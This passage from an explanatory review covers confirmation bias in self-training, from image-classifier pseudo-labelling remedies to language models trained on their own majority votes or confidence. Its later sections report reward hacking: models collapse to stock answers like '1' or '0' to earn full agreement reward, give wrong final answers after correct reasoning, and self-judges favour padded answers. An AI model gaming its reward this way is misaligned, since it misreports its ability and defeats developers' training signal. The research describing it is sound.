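Increasing the anchoring to 64 true labels per batch pushed the error with 500 labels back up to 19.40%, presumably because the network saw the same few images too often and too few of the others. The result also depended on the network. With both remedies, a different design with 1.5 million parameters had an error of 29.50%. Arazo and colleagues found that it was fitting the wrong pseudo-labels while failing to learn the true ones properly. Adding a little dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the error to 14.14%, but adding more raised it to 30.56%. With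 4,000 labels the same network had an error of 6.40%, so a developer who tested it only with plentiful labels would have missed the problem.

Anchoring relies on the correctly labelled examples being worth repeating. *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (2024) points out that the usual account of pseudo-labelling overlooks the quality of the labelled data. Even correctly labelled images can still be poor training examples. Sohn and colleagues tested their method with one labelled image per class. With the most typical image of each class, the network reached a median accuracy of 78%. With outliers, such as oddly framed or unusual examples, it reached 10%, the same as guessing. The labels were meant to provide an outside check in both cases, but ten unrepresentative images gave the network too little information to learn from.

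### Early mistakes and weak classes

The same amount of correct guidance can help more at the start of training than later. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, tested this on a toy problem in which a small network separates points that form two interlocking crescents. They grouped nearby points to produce extra pseudo-labels, which early in training were mostly more accurate than the network's own. They then blended the extra labels with the network's for five epochs, beginning either at the start of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Over 20 repetitions, accuracy was highest when the blending came at the start.

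Early help would improve the network more than late help even if late mistakes were just as easy to correct, because the network's own labels are worst at the beginning. Better evidence of entrenchment from the same experiments is that the network corrected few of its remaining wrong pseudo-labels after about 25 of the 200 training steps. With five, ten or twenty true labels per class, it was already accurate by then, but with two per class it settled at a much lower accuracy.

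The same thing appeared on CIFAR-10 with only ten true labels. Here Wen and colleagues compared four ways of starting.

| Choice of the ten labelled images | Extra pseudo-labels at the start | Accuracy | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 58.17% | 13.01 |
| Random | Yes | 68.01% | 15.96 |
| Typical images | No | 76.65% | 5.29 |
| Typical images | Yes | 82.95% | 5.45 |

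The extra labels helped even though only about 71% of them were right when the ten images were typical ones. The differences between single rows are uncertain because the three runs varied widely. Choosing the images well had the larger effect, and it also made the outcome depend less on chance. The extra labels helped prevent entrenchment early in training, but Wen and colleagues had to withdraw them after that phase. By the end of training the network's own labels were better, and the old ones held it back and could entrench errors themselves.

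Some classes also start out worse than others, and Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, asked what happens to them. For each class they compared three networks. One learned from the few true labels, a second also used unlabelled images, and a third had true labels for everything. The benefit ratio is the share of the possible improvement that a class actually received:

$$\text{benefit ratio} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{baseline}}},$$

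where $a_{\text{baseline}}$, $a_{\text{semi}}$ and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ are the accuracies of the three networks on that class. Suppose automobiles go from 60% to 84%, and full labels would have given 90%. Their ratio is 0.8. If dogs go from 40% to 38% and full labels would have given 80%, their ratio is −0.05.

Across several image and text datasets and three training methods, classes with higher starting accuracy tended to have higher ratios. The weakest classes had ratios close to zero, and some had negative ratios. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on automobiles started high and kept rising. Accuracy on dogs started low and stayed low when every class had 25 labels, and it fell when half of the classes had only 12. Average accuracy almost always rose, so it did not show these losses. The 100-question example in the previous section had the same pattern.

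The effect can also occur between social groups. Zhu and colleagues tested the detection of toxic online comments, grouping the comments by whether they were toxic and by the race of the people they mentioned. With 400 labels drawn at random, three of the eight groups had negative benefit ratios, from −8% to −14%. Balancing the groups in both the labelled and the unlabelled data left one negative ratio. Balancing them and doubling the labels to 800 left none, and the ratios then ranged from 4% to 25%. The figures for single groups vary widely between settings, so the narrowing of the whole range is better evidence than any one of them. Developers can balance only the groups they know about, and most collections of digits would not have a separate category for crossed sevens.

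### Confidence thresholds

The most common remedy is to train only on confident pseudo-labels. Suppose a classifier has assigned 1,000 pseudo-labels and 100 are wrong. A confidence threshold that keeps 700 of the right labels and 20 of the wrong ones lowers the error rate from 10% to 20 in 720, or 2.8%. If it keeps 700 right labels and 80 wrong ones, the error rate is 80 in 780, or 10.3%, so the classifier has lost 220 training examples without reducing the error rate.

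About 78% of the right labels pass in both cases, but 20% of the wrong ones pass in the first case and 80% in the second. A threshold therefore helps only if wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. Confirmation bias raises the confidence of wrong answers, so a filter that works as in the first case early in training may later work as in the second. The developer would not notice this from the number of labels that pass, because 720 and 780 are close.

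In FixMatch, a method by Sohn and colleagues, the network first classifies a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, such as one shifted by a few pixels. If the probability it gives some class meets a fixed threshold of 95%, that class becomes the pseudo-label. The network then has to predict the same label for a heavily distorted copy of the image. Few predictions reach 95% early on, so the network starts with few pseudo-labels and gains more as it improves. With 250 true labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy, while plain pseudo-labelling got about half of the images right.

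Sohn and colleagues also varied the threshold, in a separate training run for each value.

| Threshold | Pseudo-labels that pass at the end of training | Wrong labels among those that pass | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Stricter thresholds left more accurate labels, as in the first case of the worked example. The last row has the most accurate labels, but it has fewer of them and its test error is no lower. These are single runs on one set of 250 labels, so the differences of a few tenths of a point between the lower rows could be due to chance.

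The threshold needed the heavy distortion to do this. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortion with a slight one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. A 95% threshold evidently can't stop a network from collapsing if the network has an easy way to become confident. The heavy distortion makes it harder for the network to become confident, because it has to recognise the dog in an altered picture as well. It also supplies the neighbouring examples that Wei and colleagues' theory depends on.

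A single threshold slows learning on difficult classes. If the network is rarely 95% sure that an image shows a dog, few dog images pass the threshold, and it learns little more about dogs. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave each class its own threshold. It counted the unlabelled images that the network confidently assigned to each class and lowered the threshold for classes with low counts. In its formula, a class with half as many confident images as the leading class gets a threshold of 0.32 instead of 0.95. After 200,000 training steps on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FlexMatch reached 94.29% accuracy, while FixMatch reached 56.35% and had still learned half of the classes poorly. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, FlexMatch lowered the final error from 46.42% to 39.94%.

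*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* notes that FlexMatch assumes that classes are about equally common and that a low count means a class is hard. The first assumption fails on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, because some digits occur much more often than others. FlexMatch raised the error there from 3.81% to 8.19% with 40 labels and from 1.96% to 6.72% with 1,000. Zhang, Wang and colleagues think that the rarer digits never reached the count of the most common one, so their thresholds stayed low even after the network had learned them well, and kept letting in wrong labels. Mild imbalance did less harm. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with between 732 and 1,300 images per class, FlexMatch still lowered the error by almost two points.

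Confidence can also mislead because neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so answers given with 95% confidence are right less than 95% of the time. *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) added a second test, which measured how much the predicted probability varied when the network ran ten times on each image with different parts switched off. The method kept a pseudo-label only if its probability was at least 0.7 and the standard deviation across runs was at most 0.05. Confidence was closest to actual accuracy for the labels whose probability varied least. With 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, the method's error was 8.18%, compared with 21% to 22% for two earlier pseudo-labelling methods.

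However, Arazo and colleagues had reached 6.85% using every pseudo-label, with the same number of labels and the same kind of network, so careful selection is evidently just one of several ways to limit confirmation bias. The ten runs also share nearly all of their weights. Their predictions will differ when an image is ambiguous to the network, but if it has learned to label crossed sevens confidently as fours, all ten may give the same wrong answer.

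### A slower teacher

With all of these filters, the network evaluates its own labels. Other remedies take the labels from a slightly different network. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) explains why that might help. When the same model is both teacher and student, and the pseudo-labels outweigh the true labels, the model goes on predicting its own earlier targets and stops learning anything new.

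Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, used a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. After each step, the teacher's weights become

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the student's current weights and $\alpha$ is a number a little below 1. The student learns from the true labels and also from the teacher's predictions on unlabelled images. With 250 labels on SVHN, the error was 4.35%, lower than an earlier averaging method achieved with 1,000.

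The averaging protects against brief mistakes. If $\alpha$ is 0.99 and the student goes wrong, the faulty weights make up about 10% of the teacher after ten steps and more than 99% after 500. A mistake that the student makes from the beginning is also in the teacher from the beginning. In the comparison by Sohn and colleagues, this method had an error of 3.57% on house numbers and 32.32% on CIFAR-10, with 250 labels in each case. One likely reason is that digits are easy enough for the early predictions to be mostly right, while those on CIFAR-10 are not.

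### Co-training

A more independent teacher would be a second model that uses different evidence. Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed this in 1998 under the name co-training. Their task was to recognise the home pages of university courses. One classifier used only the words on a page, and the other used only the words in links pointing to it. Each labelled the pages it was most confident about, and both then trained on the enlarged set.

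Their analysis assumes that each view contains enough information to classify a page by itself, and that the views are independent once the class is known. Among course pages, for example, the words on a page don't help predict the words in the links to it. Suppose the first classifier wrongly labels some pages because they contain the word "syllabus". If the views are independent, the links to those pages look like a random sample of links to pages of their true class. The wrong labels are then random noise to the second classifier, which can still learn the right rule with enough examples.

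Checking one classifier's labels against another's removes more mistakes when their errors are independent. Suppose two classifiers each get 10% of cases wrong on a task with two classes, and the developer keeps only the labels on which they agree. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so 1.2% of the agreed labels are wrong. If half of each classifier's errors are shared, both are right 85% of the time and both are wrong 5% of the time, so 5.6% of the agreed labels are wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, 10% of the agreed labels are wrong, the same as with one classifier, even though the second appears to confirm them.

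A photograph has no obvious second view. Its left and right halves share the same light and background, and two networks that learn from the same images tend to make the same mistakes. Arazo and colleagues describe Deep Co-Training, a version of co-training for image networks that tries to create a difference between the two networks. It trains them to agree on ordinary images but to respond differently to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. In the results that Arazo and colleagues collected, its error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels was 9.03%, compared with 11.41% for the averaged teacher. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, its error was higher than the averaged teacher's, at 38.77% compared with 36.08%.

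Agreement between models has also helped outside image classification. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (Ding, Yin and colleagues, 2023) deals with matching entries between two databases of facts, such as the Chinese and English entries for the same city. Ding and colleagues counted the right and wrong pseudo-labels in every round of a plain self-training method that accepted any sufficiently close match, and both numbers grew. They then trained several models separately and kept only the matches that all the models made. They also required each entry to have at most one partner, which ruled out some errors without relying on agreement between models. Together, the two rules removed all the conflicting matches and most of the other wrong ones.

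Training classifiers separately removes mistakes that come from chance, such as from the random starting weights, but does much less to remove mistakes that come from the data. If the 600 labelled digits include no crossed sevens, ten separately trained classifiers may all label crossed sevens as fours.

### Easy examples first, and a fresh start each round

Curriculum methods change the order in which pseudo-labels enter training. *Revisiting Self-Training with Regularized Pseudo-Labeling for Tabular Data* (2023) describes curriculum pseudo-labelling as starting with a fixed share of the unlabelled examples, those with the highest confidence, and increasing that share each round until all are included. In *Curriculum Labeling*, Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues (2021) combined this approach with resetting the network's weights before every round.

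Suppose the share starts at 20% and there are 10,000 unlabelled images. The first round uses the 2,000 most confident pseudo-labels, the second uses 4,000, and the fifth uses all of them. A threshold of 95% might have passed 9,000 images in the first round if the network was overconfident, or 50 if it was underconfident. A ranking lets the developer set the number and depends only on the order of the confidence scores, but that order still has to put right answers above wrong ones. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* adds that a good curriculum is hard to design and often needs a hand-made rule for what counts as easy. An image can also be easy for the wrong reason. If the network identifies ships by the blue water around them, its first and most confident ship labels may include a blue car beside a lake.

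Restarting from random weights removes the mistakes that continual training would carry over. The network can then relearn an old mistake only from the labels, and if most similar images are labeled correctly, it may learn the correct rule instead. Rizve and colleagues also restarted their network, which they said was to limit the spread of errors, and they assigned new pseudo-labels to every image in each round.

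Continuing from the same weights also leaves a network almost nothing to learn from its own labels. *Re-distributing Biased Pseudo Labels for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) demonstrates this with a network that labels every part of an image. When the network went on training on its own latest labels, its loss was very low from the first step because it had already fitted them. Adding more of the unlabelled images raised the starting loss only a little, since most of the added images were easy. Distorting the images more strongly gave the network something new to learn.

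Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues reached 94.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and name the curriculum and the restarts as the two key factors. We can't tell from that figure how much each contributed. Restarting can't fix a mistake that dominates the labels, because the new network will learn it again from them. It also requires a full training run each round, which takes little compute for a small image classifier but a lot for a large language model.

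### What pretraining changes

Developers now usually begin with a pretrained network, which has already learned general features from a large collection of images and so gives self-training a better starting point. In self-supervised pretraining, the network solves a task that needs no labels from people or from itself, such as recognising that two altered copies come from the same photograph. Wen and colleagues argue that this stage is free of confirmation bias because it uses no pseudo-labels that could be wrong.

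Pretraining doesn't remove the problem. The final layer, which turns features into class labels, still starts at random and has to learn from the few labels available. Wen and colleagues warn that its poor first pseudo-labels can quickly destroy the pretrained weights below it. They tested their full method, which chooses the images to label and supplies extra early labels, on ImageNet with pretrained networks. It raised accuracy from 30.3% to 37.3% when 0.2% of the images had true labels (two or three per class), and from 57.3% to 58.3% when 1% did (about 13 per class). The comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing the images from that of the extra labels.

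In the other experiments too, the remedies matter most when there are few true labels. Each also depends on an assumption that a developer would need to check again before using the remedy on a language model.

| Remedy | What it assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | A blend of two examples deserves a blend of their labels | The examples have no sensible blend, or the network is too prone to fit wrong labels |
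| True labels in every batch | The labelled examples are correct and typical | They are outliers, or so few that the network memorises them |
| Extra pseudo-labels at the start | They are better than the network's own early guesses | They stay in use after the network has overtaken them |
| Fixed confidence threshold | Wrong answers are less confident than right ones | Confirmation bias has made the wrong answers confident |
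| Threshold for each class | Classes are equally common, and a low count means a hard class | A class is rare, so its threshold stays low and wrong labels enter |
| Uncertainty test | Wrong answers vary when parts of the network are off | The mistake is systematic, and every run repeats it |
| Slow-moving teacher | The student's mistakes are brief | The mistake lasts long enough to fill the average |
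| Co-training | Each view is sufficient, and the views are independent within a class | The views share errors, so agreement confirms them |
| Curriculum | The most confident examples are the most reliable | A misleading cue makes some wrong answers look easy |
| Restarting the weights | Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar examples | The wrong labels dominate, and the new network learns them again |

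## Experiments with language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Shafayat and colleagues built a reinforcement-learning method called Self-Rewarded Training, based on the agreement reward, and ran it long enough to see both its gains and its failure. They and other researchers then tried several remedies that had helped image classifiers.

### Self-Rewarded Training, step by step

Most of the runs used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining on mathematics. In each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A program extracted the final answers, and solutions with the majority answer to their problem earned a reward of 1, while the rest earned 0. The model was then updated once, and the updated model's majority answers were used to set the rewards in the next step.

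The update weights each solution by its reward minus the average reward of the other 31. If 24 of the 32 solutions agree, each of the 24 gets a weight of +0.26 and each of the other eight gets −0.77. If all 32 agree, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing more from that problem.

Shafayat and colleagues tested the model on three sets of competition problems that were not in the training data. After training on 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers. The same was true after training on 919 older problems from the AIME, a harder American contest. At its peak, self-rewarded training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy.

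The third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder than MATH. Here too, the self-rewarded model at first improved about as fast as the model trained on true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. At 16 problems a step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before one full pass through the set, so repetition can't explain the collapse. On MATH, the collapse came only after more than two passes through the data, or about 1,500 steps.

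As accuracy fell, the model's self-reward and its distance from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200, it was answering every problem with a few unrelated words followed by 1. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage—" and then 1, though the correct answer is eight. As explained earlier, giving the same answer every time earns the full reward.

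The collapse was probably sudden because a stock answer only has to win a vote to be rewarded. Suppose the model has a slight habit of answering 1, and its solutions to a hard problem scatter so widely that no other answer appears more than four times. Five solutions that answer 1 are then enough to win. Each gets a weight of +0.87, and the habit grows until 1 wins on other hard problems and finally on easy ones. Five such solutions would lose on a problem where 24 others agree, which would also explain why the model collapsed sooner on the harder problems.

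### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, recorded a collapse in which the model still reasoned correctly but gave wrong final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions with a majority reward. At step 846, the model was asked how to prepare a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348 from 100 grams of water. It worked out that it needed 0.2 moles of sucrose, multiplied by 342 grams per mole and correctly got 68.4 grams, but then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward because the final answer in every other sample was also 0.

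*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in another model trained by majority vote. The model correctly computed 109 + 33 = 142 and then reported 0 as the value.

These models could still solve the problems, but they no longer reported the solutions. A developer who scored only final answers would conclude that the models had lost the ability. The experiments were not designed to determine how many true labels it would take to get the models to report their solutions again.

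A reward that also depends on the reasoning might catch this failure. Yang, Fu and colleagues describe one called CoVo, from the paper in which Zhang, Yao and colleagues proved convergence on the majority answer. It measures how consistently a solution's intermediate steps point to its own final answer rather than to the answers in other samples. A final answer of 0 after a derivation of 68.4 would score badly, but a derivation that led toward 0 from its first line could still score well, because the measurement comes from the model itself.

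### Test-time training on thirty problems

A majority reward needs no answer key, so developers can also use it to train a model on the same questions they are about to test it on. This is called test-time reinforcement learning. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 7.5% to 22.1% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and from 59.1% to 80.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Training on the true answers to the AIME problems brought accuracy to 62.7%, but this is an upper bound and not a fair measure of ability, because it shows how well the model can fit answers it has been given.

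Shafayat and colleagues ran Self-Rewarded Training on the same 30 problems and saw no collapse. By the end, the model gave the same answer on each attempt at nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high, so the answers must have differed between problems. They suggest that the model soon settled on one line of reasoning for each problem, after which all the weights were zero and training effectively stopped. With thousands of problems, disagreements keep arising, and giving one stock answer to every problem, which removes them all, becomes easier to learn than thousands of separate solutions.

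They offer this as a conjecture, and later evidence supports only part of it. Rahman and colleagues' science model trained on only 1,024 problems and collapsed after about 500 steps, when it had seen each problem about 31 times. Collapse therefore doesn't require a constant supply of new problems. A set too large for the model to settle each problem separately may be enough.

A run that doesn't collapse can still entrench errors. Yang, Xia and colleagues found that the share of samples giving the majority answer rose much faster under majority labels than under true ones. Once that share reached its limit, accuracy levelled off, at around step 125. If nearly all samples agreed by then, an accuracy of 22% means the model was consistently right on about seven problems and consistently wrong on about 23.

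The loss of alternatives isn't always that complete. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues applied test-time majority training to the same model on 83 problems from the AMC, an easier contest. Its average accuracy rose from 17% to 44%. With 64 attempts per problem, it found the right answer at least once on 86% of the problems, up from 76% before training. So on most problems where the majority was wrong, the model still sometimes produced the right answer, and an outside check introduced at that point could have rewarded it.

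Yang, Xia and colleagues tried to keep the model from settling on one answer too quickly by giving less weight to problems whose samples contain few distinct answers. With 32 samples, this penalty would apply to problems with three or fewer distinct answers. They combined it with votes weighted by confidence, and one version raised the average over three tests from 51.6% to 53.3%. The penalty changes how quickly the model moves towards the majority answer, but that answer is still the target.

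### Which models and data withstand weak supervision

Rahman and colleagues compared models from the Qwen and Llama families on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs. They kept only problems that a model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. Under a majority reward, only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved without collapsing. The general-purpose Qwen models collapsed on science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose.

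In another experiment, they corrupted part of an answer key. For a chosen share of problems, they replaced the true answer with the wrong answer that the model gave most often in 96 attempts. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with a clean key. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science when 70% were wrong, but the Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, had already deteriorated when 50% were wrong.

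General-purpose Qwen models did not collapse when rewarded for matching an answer key full of their own most common mistakes, but they did collapse on the same subject when the majority vote supplied the labels. The comparison is not clean, because the experiments differ in other ways, including the number of problems, but it suggests that wrong labels are not the main cause of collapse. A fixed wrong label rewards one wrong answer to one problem, whereas a majority label changes with the model's answers, so the model can raise its reward by changing the labels.

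The models that withstood weak supervision were also slower to reach their maximum reward. When Rahman and colleagues trained on only eight mathematics problems with true answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach its maximum and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. OpenAI's o3 judged whether the reasoning in each solution supported its answer. Llama's reasoning failed to support its correct answers much more often than Qwen's did, which suggests that Llama was memorising. Llama's solutions were also more varied than Qwen's, so variety alone did not enable a model to withstand weak supervision.

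To test whether better reasoning was the cause, Rahman and colleagues trained some versions of the Llama base model on the full reasoning behind the answers to 43,500 mathematics problems, and others on the final solutions to the same problems, before the reinforcement learning. Under a majority reward, only the versions that had seen the reasoning improved substantially. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gains but could not replace the reasoning examples. However, the standard run lasted 496 updates, and the science model that answered 0 was still improving at around that point.

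### Classifier remedies on language models

One test of each remedy below is whether the model could still earn full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. If it could, the remedy may slow collapse or make it less likely, but it does not remove the incentive.

**Early stopping.** Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with true answers, and used it to choose when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on this set as on the other tests, so the chosen model was close to the best on all of them. Early stopping needs few labels and lets the developer keep a version from before the collapse. But it doesn't change the reward, and the model would still collapse if training continued. A set this small will show a collapse clearly, but it can easily miss a drop in accuracy on one kind of problem.

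**Labels from a frozen model.** They also had the original model vote on every problem once, stored the answers and trained on those. Accuracy was similar to that of the self-rewarded model, and training stayed stable. Stored labels prevent the collapse because answering 1 to everything is rewarded only on problems whose stored label is 1. However, every mistake in the original votes stays in the labels throughout training.

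Shafayat and colleagues selected the easiest third of the problems in DAPO in two ways, by the original model's accuracy and by how often its samples agreed, which requires no answer key. The model did not collapse in three passes through either set, about 1,090 steps, although on the full set it had begun to fail by step 600. It also came close to the accuracy of a model trained on true answers to all of DAPO. The self-reward quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there, which left the model little to gain from further agreement. They say collapse could still occur with longer training, so the evidence supports only the claim that training on easier problems delays it.

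*Co-rewarding* trains a model on two versions of each problem. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites the original with new wording and a new setting but the same answer. The model being trained answers each version eight times, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. This resembles co-training, but one model answers both versions, so a misconception that survives rewording will still be rewarded. The model can also still earn reward by answering 0 to both. Training was stable on 7,500 problems from MATH but collapsed on 14,109 from DAPO, so this remedy also only delays collapse. Exchanging the labels contributed little to the scores. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on both versions of the MATH problems but gave each its own majority label, accuracy on AMC was 49.7%, compared with 51.2% with the exchange.

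**A slowly updated teacher.** The second version of Co-rewarding takes its labels from the majority vote of a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's, an approach Tarvainen and Valpola used for images. The student isn't rewarded for a stock answer until the teacher gives it too. This version stayed stable on every training set, including DAPO, where plain majority voting collapsed under the same conditions. The teacher's labels became more accurate during training, whereas a frozen teacher's labels hardly improved.

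The table shows accuracy after training on DAPO, including two confidence rewards.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.4% | 20.9% | 39.2% | 10.5% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 61.8% | 49.4% | 25.9% |
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 17.6% |
| Two phrasings | 78.4% | 51.2% | 46.0% | 20.9% |
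| Frozen teacher | 78.0% | 51.7% | 45.0% | 17.9% |
| Slow-moving teacher | 80.6% | 54.4% | 49.8% | 19.7% |
| Slow-moving teacher and two phrasings | 81.6% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 21.8% |
| Low entropy | 79.4% | 45.5% | 44.0% | 17.3% |
| Self-certainty | 82.0% | 49.9% | 42.4% | 17.3% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that majority voting collapsed, with the accuracy of its pseudo-labels close to zero by the end of training. A model in that state could hardly solve 79% of MATH-500, so the scores for majority voting probably come from versions saved before the collapse. If so, the table compares the methods at their best, and the gap between them at the end of training was much wider.

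It is less clear that the slow-moving teacher would stay stable in a longer run. The runs on DAPO lasted at most 330 steps of 128 problems each. At each step, the teacher's weights move about 1% of the way toward the student's at the start of a run, and almost not at all by the end. If the student went wrong in the last quarter of such a run, less than 5% of the teacher's weights would come from the faulty student by the end. If the same schedule were stretched over ten times as many steps, that share would rise to roughly a third. Once the teacher had adopted a stock answer, the student would earn full reward for giving it, so this remedy weakens the feedback without removing it.

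**Filters for uncertain votes.** Yang, Fu and colleagues describe two methods that work like the confidence thresholds in image classification. SCRL discards a majority answer when the vote is too uncertain and adds negative labels, which count against an answer, based on the model's uncertainty. TTRL-Guard detects signs that the right answer is disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. They conclude that both methods reduce confirmation bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

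These filters can delay a collapse, and perhaps avoid one in a run of limited length, but they can't reverse one. Suppose a filter accepts only answers with at least 20 votes out of 32. Early in training, it would block the stock answer that wins with five votes, which is where the collapse may start. But if a stock answer still spreads until it gets all 32 votes, it passes the filter more easily than most right answers do.

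This list omits one remedy, a steady supply of true labels during training, which greatly helped Arazo and colleagues' image classifiers when combined with mixup. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using labelled data alongside the self-reward in future work.

### Rewards for confidence

Other methods skip the vote and reward the model for being sure of what it writes. One common measure is entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over the next token:

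$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06. The reward is higher when entropy is lower. A related measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely.

The collapse looks different under the two rewards because an agreement reward depends only on the final answer, while a confidence reward depends on every token. Once a text has repeated a phrase several times, a language model can predict the next repetition with near certainty, so repetition is an easy way to lower the entropy of its predictions. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model trained for low entropy ended up repeating a small set of tokens until it reached the length limit, while the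 model trained by majority vote wrote very short responses.

Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on mathematics, remained stable under a majority reward but collapsed after about 200 steps under a self-certainty reward. Majority voting at least compares several attempts, so a mistake that appears in only a few of them is outvoted. A self-certainty reward can favour a fluent mistake even if it appears only once.

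Confidence rewards produced gains before they failed. In the table above, self-certainty has the highest MATH-500 score of any self-made reward for Qwen3-8B-Base. The result doesn't carry over to the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base. After training on DAPO, that model scored 44.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with self-certainty, compared with 91.9% with the slow-moving teacher.

According to Yang, Fu and colleagues, lowering entropy helps if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and is more confident when it is right. Training can destroy this link between confidence and correctness because it rewards the model for becoming confident about everything. They report that long training of this kind can cause overconfidence, missing transition words and worse reasoning. Some methods therefore use entropy only to decide where the model should explore, and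 take the reward from an answer key.

### Models that grade their own answers

Voting works only when answers can be compared. Two essays will almost never match word for word, so for open-ended tasks a model can act as its own judge, as in Self-Rewarding Language Models. The model then avoids collapsing to a stock answer, but it can learn to produce whatever its judge scores highly for the wrong reasons.

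Suppose a good short answer deserves 8 out of 10 and a padded long one deserves 7, but the judge tends to add two points for length. The long answer then scores 9, so training favours it over the short one and makes the next model's answers longer. Because the same weights also judge the answers, training may also raise or lower the bonus the judge gives for length.

A later method, Meta-Rewarding, adds a second layer in which the model compares its own judgements and trains on the ones it rates higher. That can make the judge more careful, but a preference for length could affect both layers. Self-Taught Evaluators gives the judge a firmer training signal by fixing the verdict in advance. For each instruction, it constructs a preferred response and a deliberately inferior one, then keeps only the judgements that pick the preferred response. The fixed verdict is right only if the inferior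 response really is worse.

Yang, Fu and colleagues note that many of these systems still rely on people for initial training data, instructions or the format of the judgements, so how long they can improve depends partly on how much of that guidance remains in each round. For agents, the judge can also use evidence other than the agent's own account. ZeroGUI, a system for training agents to use graphical interfaces, has a vision-language model judge success from screenshots. It excludes the agent's claim to have succeeded and requires repeated judgements to be unanimous, which reduces false rewards. Requiring unanimity helps against the judge's occasional slips, but not against a mistake it makes every time it sees the same screen.

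### Where the gains last

The runs with a plain majority reward differ widely in how they ended, and the differences help to show what protects a model.

| Model | Training problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO, 17,398 | Peak at 400 to 600 steps, then collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, 12,000 | Collapse after more than two passes, about 1,500 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 | No collapse in three passes, about 1,090 steps |
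| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Older AIME problems, 919 | No collapse in ten passes, about 570 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024, 30 | Accuracy levels off and holds |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics, 1,024 | Stable |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science, 1,024 | Brief gain, then collapse after about 500 steps |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics, 1,024 | Worse accuracy despite a rising reward |

The gains lasted longest where the model already had a working method for the problems. Its correct solutions then tended to agree with one another, so a stock answer could rarely become the most common one. This fits the theory, in which the right answer has to be the most common one at the start, and the effect of teaching Llama to reason first. A larger model size did not make up for the lack of such a method. Qwen3-14B-Base, a general-purpose model and the largest that Shafayat and colleagues tested, was stable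 on MATH but collapsed on DAPO.

In other runs, as with the 30 AIME problems, the gains lasted because the model's answers stopped disagreeing with each other. That preserves the accuracy the model has reached, but it also ends the improvement and leaves the remaining mistakes in place. A frozen or slowly changing source of labels protects a model differently, because the model can't as easily raise its reward by changing the labels.

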